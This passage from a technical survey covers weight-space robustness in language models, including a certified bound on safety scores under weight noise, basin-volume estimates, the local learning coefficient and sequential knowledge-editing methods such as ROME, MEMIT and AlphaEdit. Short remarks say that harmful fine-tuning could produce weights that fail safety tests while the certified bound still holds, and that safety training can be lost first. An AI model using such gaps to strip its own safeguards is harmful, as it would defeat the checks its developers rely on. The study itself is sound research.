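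For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and s(θ) = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the average safety score after a move of 0.003 is at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or 0.61. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038 and to 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler bound, in which the average score falls by at most 1/(√(2π)σ), here 133, per unit of distance. This bound guarantees only 0.50 after a move of 0.003.

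The paper gives the size of the guaranteed region as 0.01. Keeping a score of 0.5 at that distance would require an initial average of about 0.9996 instead of 0.9. Even the AdvBench run in the table above moved seven times that far.

The basin's radius in random directions is 251, about 65,000 times the guaranteed distance of 0.0038. Nearly all of this gap comes from the number of weights, d. Noise of σ per weight has a total length of σ√d. The guaranteed distance is only a small multiple of σ because it must also hold for the worst-case change, which may lie entirely in one harmful direction.

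Chen and colleagues also extend the bound to changes in the input, because changing the weights that turn tokens into vectors can mimic replacing a token. The bound is useful only for tokens with nearly identical vectors, such as some words with and without a leading space. They call this part of the analysis heuristic.

### Why the bound does not cover the deployed model

Developers normally deploy θ′ without adding noise, but the theorem bounds s(θ′), the average score over noisy copies of θ′, not S(θ′), the score of θ′ itself. The average can be 0.9 even if θ′ scores zero, because a single point contributes nothing to the average. The theorem therefore does not rule out that harmful fine-tuning could find weights that fail every test while most of their noisy copies pass.

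A developer could add noise once and deploy the result, but that copy may score below the average for noisy copies. If the average is 0.9, at most 20% of noisy copies can score 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.9. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a tighter limit if the score has a finite Lipschitz constant. A score that counts correct answers has no such constant, because it jumps whenever an answer flips. Drawing fresh noise for every request would keep the expected score at s(θ′), but it would require changing billions of weights each time.

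### The volume of a region

Because the radius of a basin varies so much with direction, some researchers measure its volume instead. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the volume of the set of weights that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without changing the outputs by more than a tolerance. They measure this change by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the possible outputs. Limiting the KL divergence is a stricter criterion than requiring an unchanged benchmark score.

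A basin's ordinary volume can be infinite, since some weights have no effect on any test input. Its size can instead be measured as the probability that the random initial weights drawn before training would fall inside it. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, and a tolerance of 0.01, this probability is estimated at 1 in 10^360,000,000, or a factor of about 10⁻¹² per weight. The probability is so small because small factors multiply across millions of dimensions. Halving a basin's width in every direction would divide its volume by about 10^9,000,000.

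The simplest way to estimate ordinary volume is to pick random directions, find the radius r in each at which the change exceeds the tolerance, and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. The estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low. For example, an ellipsoid with 1,000 dimensions, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 100, has the same volume as a ball with a radius of 10, the geometric mean. But in almost every random direction, its edge is only about 1.4 from the center, because a small movement along the short axes is enough to leave the ellipsoid. The estimate is then too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

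Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient information that training already provides. The result is still a lower bound with very high probability, and they don't know how close it is to the true value.

They found smaller volumes for an image classifier deliberately trained to perform badly on new images. The volume for Pythia-31M also shrank during training, but Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their small GPT-2 model widened. Both findings can be right because the studies used different criteria, and because volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, while the typical distance in a random direction depends mostly on the short radii.

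### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines it so that multiplying a small tolerance by a multiplies the volume by about a^λ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the full law for a small tolerance ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1),

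where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that determines the logarithmic correction. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains, researchers measure the volume within a ball of some chosen radius around the trained weights.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the local learning coefficient λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The coefficient is lower if, in some directions, the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a quadratic. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that for neural networks λ differs from d/2 and depends on the training data.

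Two losses with two weights, x and y, show the effect. For x² + y², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For x²y², the loss is zero along both axes, so the region is a cross with arms that narrow away from the centre. Inside the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, its area is

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = ½ and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
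|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,068 |

Both losses are zero at the origin, but the region for x²y² is much larger, and its advantage grows as the tolerance tightens.

Scherlis and Belrose measured how their basin volumes changed with the tolerance and found an exponent of about n/2, as for an ordinary bowl. They suggest that their result differs from other measurements of λ because they used the KL divergence instead of the loss, or because weighting by the initial distribution limits how much flat directions contribute.

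*Simple versus Short*, an online essay, gives one reason to expect a link between λ and tolerance to errors. It considers a program in which each symbol has a small chance of being misread. If the program can correct some of these errors, its output changes more slowly as the error rate rises from zero, which lowers λ. For example, running a program three times and taking a majority vote reduces a 1% failure rate to about 0.03%, if the runs fail independently. The essay cautions that nobody knows whether neural network training favours this kind of error correction.

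### A large region with a near edge

*Almost Bayesian* states the intuition that changing the weights at a simple or flat point should not change the loss. This can fail for the loss x²y². With a tolerance of 0.0001, the nearest edge of its low-loss region is about 0.14 from the origin, compared with 0.01 for x² + y². But at (1, 0), where the loss is also zero, the edge is only 0.01 away in the y direction. Any number of steps along the x-axis would leave the loss at zero, but two steps of 0.005 in the y direction reach the edge, even though the region has 714 times the area of the one for x² + y² within the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1.

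The coefficient λ is ½ at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it doesn't reflect this difference. It also doesn't depend on the overall steepness of the loss. Multiplying x² + y² by 10,000 leaves λ at 1 but brings the edge 100 times closer.

In a large model, a nearby edge can have almost no effect on a region's volume. If a region has a radius of 251 in each of 7 billion directions, reducing the radius in one direction to 0.01 shrinks the volume by a factor of about 25,000. This is 4.4 orders of magnitude, which is negligible compared with the hundreds of millions of orders in the estimate for Pythia-31M. Random tests would also rarely find the edge. A random move of length 251 typically goes only 0.003 in that direction, so it would cross the edge less than once in 1,000 attempts, while a single step of 0.011 aimed in that direction would cross it.

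A small volume is more informative than a large one about the distance to the nearest edge. If the nearest edge is at distance r, the region contains a ball of radius r, so its ordinary volume is at least that of the ball. A proven upper bound on the volume would therefore limit how far away the nearest edge could be. Scherlis and Belrose's estimates are lower bounds, so they can't provide this limit. Each radius measured to make the estimates does provide one, because the nearest edge can't be further away than an edge already found.

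## Repeated editing and fine-tuning as sequences of weight changes

Developers also change a model's weights on purpose. In knowledge editing, they adjust a few weight matrices of a language model to change its answer to one question, such as who leads a country, while trying to keep its other answers the same. Repeating this for every outdated fact produces a long sequence of small weight changes, one for each fact.

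### Storing one fact

Most of the methods below are locate-and-edit methods. They change the second of the two matrices in a layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. Editors treat this matrix, W, as a lookup table. When the model has read a subject's name, the input to W is a vector k, called the key, and the output Wk is called the value. An edit has three steps:

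1. Choose the layer, usually with a test of which layers most influence the model's answer.
2. Use gradient descent to find a new value, v, that would make the model give the new answer. No weights change yet.
3. Solve a least-squares problem for the weight change that turns k into v and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

For one fact, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give the usual solution as

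Δ = rkᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹, where r = v − Wk.

K₀ contains the keys of the knowledge to preserve, which editing methods estimate from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Without K₀, the smallest change that stores the fact is rkᵀ/‖k‖², as in Evans and Tanner's formula for a single layer. The early method ROME edits one layer, while its successor MEMIT spreads each edit over several.

Many tests use CounterFact, a collection of false statements, such as one that names the wrong twin city for Porto. Researchers check the edited facts, paraphrases of them, and neighbouring facts about other subjects. An answer usually passes if the model gives it a higher probability than one alternative, so a ruined model scores about 50%, not zero.

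### Gradual, then sudden forgetting

Early editing methods worked well for single facts but not for long sequences of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) edited GPT-J (6 billion weights) and the smaller GPT2-XL one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly began to get earlier edits and neighbouring facts wrong. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost most of its earlier edits and could no longer do ordinary language tasks. With MEMIT, GPT-J reached this point after about 1,400 edits.

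Under ROME, editing a single fact could cause the collapse. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made one of these disabling edits first, on an unedited model, it still ruined the model. On average, disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The number of edits before collapse under ROME therefore depended partly on where such an edit came in the sequence. Under MEMIT, the edits that triggered collapse did not ruin the model when made first, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

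### How updates add up

Suppose two updates each have size 0.5. If both are (0.5, 0), they add up to a change of size 1. If the second is (0, 0.5) instead, the total is (0.5, 0.5), whose size is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. In general, N updates of size s add up to a change of size sN if they all point in the same direction, and s√N if they are all perpendicular to each other. The number of updates that can all be perpendicular is limited by the number of entries, which is two in this example but can be millions in a weight matrix.

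Slight alignment is enough to make a large difference. If the average cosine of the angle between two updates is c, the total size is

s√(N + N(N − 1)c).

For 10,000 updates of size 0.5, this is 50 when c = 0, about 500 when c = 0.01, and 5,000 when c = 1.

A new update can also interfere with an earlier fact, which is a separate problem from the total distance the weights move. The update rkᵀ/‖k‖², which changes the value for key k by r, also changes the value for an earlier key k′ by r(k·k′)/‖k‖². This change is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular. But two updates can be perpendicular even when their keys are not, because their value changes may be perpendicular instead. Making updates perpendicular therefore limits the total distance but doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

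### Projecting updates away from stored knowledge

In a small example, W has a single row, (2, 1). The key (1, 0) belongs to a stored fact and has the value 2. The key (0.6, 0.8) also has the value 2, and an edit should raise it to 3. The smallest update that does so is (0.6, 0.8), which has size 1, but it also raises the stored fact's value to 2.6. The update (0, 1.25) also raises the second key's value to 3, but leaves the stored fact's value at 2.

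The second update has no component along the stored key, but it is 25% larger than the first. Projection therefore slows the damage by reducing interference, not by keeping the weights closer to their starting values. If the new key were almost parallel to the stored one, say (0.995, 0.1), raising its value by 1 would take a projected update of size 10.

The ordinary least-squares formula would also choose (0, 1.25) here, because one update can satisfy both requirements. With 100,000 preserved keys, usually no update can satisfy them all, and the formula has to compromise. AlphaEdit instead gives priority to the preserved keys. It computes a matrix P that removes the part of an update that would affect them, and stores a batch of new facts with

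Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

K₁ holds the new keys, R the required changes in their values, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The term with Kₚ discourages changes to those edits, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large updates.

In exact arithmetic, P would confine updates to the null space of the preserved keys, which contains the directions orthogonal to all of them. With so many keys, such directions seldom exist. Fang and colleagues therefore allow updates along eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

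AlphaEdit stored 2,000 CounterFact facts in each of three models. It scored between 98.9% and 99.75% on the edited facts and between 94% and 96% on paraphrases. The score for neighbouring facts fell in every model, from 89.5% to 67.9% in Llama 3 8B. That model's results on six general language tasks stayed near their original level through 3,000 facts, while the results of models edited with older methods approached zero after 2,000.

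These experiments stored 100 facts with each update, so 2,000 facts required only 20 successive weight changes. Editing one fact at a time is harder. AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and after about 4,000 in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

### Growth of the edited matrix

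The edited matrices also grow in norm as edits accumulate. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) stored 10,000 facts in Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The Euclidean norm of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and rose more than tenfold with MEMIT, while the matrices in other layers stayed the same.

This growth matters because a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, so an output much longer than the rest dominates the sum. Before editing, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the combined length of all these outputs. After editing, it made up 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the layers edited by MEMIT made up 85%. The new facts then outweigh information from other layers, which the model may need for other tasks.

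Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain why the growth can accelerate. For the simple update rkᵀ/‖k‖²,

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

In the example, the smallest update changes the row from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8). Its squared length rises from 5 to 10, and the formula gives the same increase, 3² − 2² = 5. The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the reported measurements, the new values also became longer as the norm grew, so each edit tended to make the next one larger. If every edit increased the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm itself would be ten times as large after about 4,600 edits.

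One remedy is to penalise distance from the original weights. ENCORE, the method of Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, adds such a penalty to MEMIT's least-squares problem. It also stops the search for v as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely. Without this early stop, AlphaEdit gave edited facts in Llama 3 8B an average probability of 75%, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in training.

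Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), the method of Liu, Zhu and colleagues, breaks the feedback by rescaling every new value to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. If the matrix grows too large, the values it produces become longer than the new values that replace them, and further edits tend to shrink the matrix.

The table compares results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact. Scores are percentages after the last edit.

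| Method and source | Facts | Updates | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | Normal |
| AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues) | 2,000 | 20 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | Held |
| AlphaEdit (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100 | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | Declined |
| ENCORE (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | Held |
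| MEMIT (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) | 20,877 | 20,877 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | Near zero by about 4,000 |
| AlphaEdit (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) | 20,877 | 20,877 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | Near zero by about 4,000 |
| NAS (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) | 20,877 | 20,877 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | Mostly held |

MEMIT's scores for edited and neighbouring facts add up to 100% before rounding. We would expect this if the model's output no longer depended on the prompt, since the neighbouring facts share the edited fact's original answer. With NAS, the model still worked and retained nearly all its edits, but its score for neighbouring facts was 29 points lower than before editing. It also became noticeably worse at telling whether two sentences were paraphrases.

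Norm growth can't be the whole explanation for collapse. Adding NAS suppressed the explosive growth in both AlphaEdit and MEMIT. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at about 4,000 edits, then lasted through the end of the test, but MEMIT still collapsed, at 1,500 edits instead of 400. The direction of the changes probably matters too. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) links general ability to the directions in which the original matrices stretch their inputs most. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and a method that protects them preserved much of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

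### Accounting for earlier edits

Liu, Liu and colleagues prove limits on how much the norm can grow after t edits, assuming that keys and required value changes stay below fixed sizes and that the keys cover all directions well enough.

- If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to t.
- If each edit includes the earlier keys in its least-squares problem, the matrix it inverts grows with t. The t-th update then has a size of at most a constant divided by t, and the total grows like 1 + log t, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits.
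- If each new set of weights equals the solution for all t facts at once, the limit is constant.

The linear limit is compatible with the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured, because the limit assumes bounded value changes and an expanding matrix violates that assumption.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also derive an update that achieves the constant limit. It computes each fact's key and required change from the original weights and keeps a running sum over the keys. The result is the same as editing all the facts at once, but only if a single layer changes or the layers have independent objectives. Rounding errors can still build up.

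They tested this update on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. Success on edited facts fell from 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits to 91.3% at the end, and success on paraphrases fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The norms of the five edited matrices rose by 4% to 25% over the same period. The score for unrelated facts was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% at the end, so it's hard to agree with their description of high performance on all three measures.

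### Two million facts

The longest sequence comes from *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The method combines a layer's input with the gradient for the desired answer, and rescales both using a running average and standard deviation over all edits so far. It then solves a least-squares problem for the weight update, without needing to locate the subject of the fact. On 20,000 facts, removing the rescaling cut average success from 84% to 36%, and freezing the running statistics cut it to 1%.

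UltraEdit stored 2 million facts in each of four models with 6 to 8 billion weights, using 20,000 updates of 100 facts each. Llama 3 8B then correctly answered 83.5% of edited questions, 79.1% of paraphrases and 78.1% of unrelated questions. Its score on unrelated questions was higher than after only 20,000 facts, when it was 68.7%, so this score doesn't show how many old answers stayed the same. Practice on millions of similar questions may have helped the model answer unrelated ones.

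Gu and colleagues tested general ability only up to 20,000 facts, or 200 updates, where it barely changed, so we can't infer from these results that a model keeps its other abilities after 2 million facts. Batch size also seems to matter. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran UltraEdit one fact at a time on Llama 3 8B, it scored 77.6% on 19,086 edited questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. In the original tests, it scored 90.1% on 20,000 ZsRE questions edited in batches of 100.

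*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) offers an explanation of why this rescaling works. It finds that the updates become nearly perpendicular as editing continues and that their norms stay bounded. By the formula above, the norm of their sum would then grow roughly like √N.

Other approaches make changes sparser or keep them out of the weights. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit only a small circuit of components tied to each fact, and report that three model families kept their MMLU and mathematics results after 3,000 edits. *UniEdit* (2025) found that GRACE, which retrieves edits from a separate store, hardly deteriorated as edits accumulated, but did little better than an unedited model on reworded questions.

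On a harder test, performance can decline after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether models could still use edited facts when following instructions. With RoSE, the editing method it proposes, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also moves the weights in small steps, and the total distance again depends on how well the steps align. Early steps on one task are likely to share a direction. Once the loss has levelled off, differences between batches of training data matter more, and the distance should grow more nearly in proportion to √N. The distances for the fine-tuned models in the previous section ranged from 0.07 to more than 1,800.

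A model can forget earlier edits even when its weights have moved only a short distance. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli compared ROME with fine-tuning the same layer under a limit on the size of each change. For GPT-J the limit was 0.00005, so 1,000 edits could move the weights by at most 0.05 in the same norm. The fine-tuned model didn't collapse suddenly, but at any time it remembered only a handful of earlier edits, far fewer than the ROME-edited model did before it collapsed. Without the limit, fine-tuning degraded the model immediately.

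Longer sequences of edits can make a model worse at the questions it was trained on. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 19,086 ZsRE facts one by one, its accuracy on the edited questions fell from 36.1% to 8.6%. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the changed matrix also rises steadily when only particular layers are fine-tuned.

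Among the abilities tested, recall of earlier edits is usually the first to decline under this kind of fine-tuning. The order in which general abilities decline seems to depend on the method. GPT2-XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed under MEMIT. That ability also declined the most under NAS, but it improved in Llama 3 8B under UltraEdit. RLEdit, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, mainly harmed the model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The effects of safety training can also be lost first, as in the fine-tuning on harmful answers described in the previous section.
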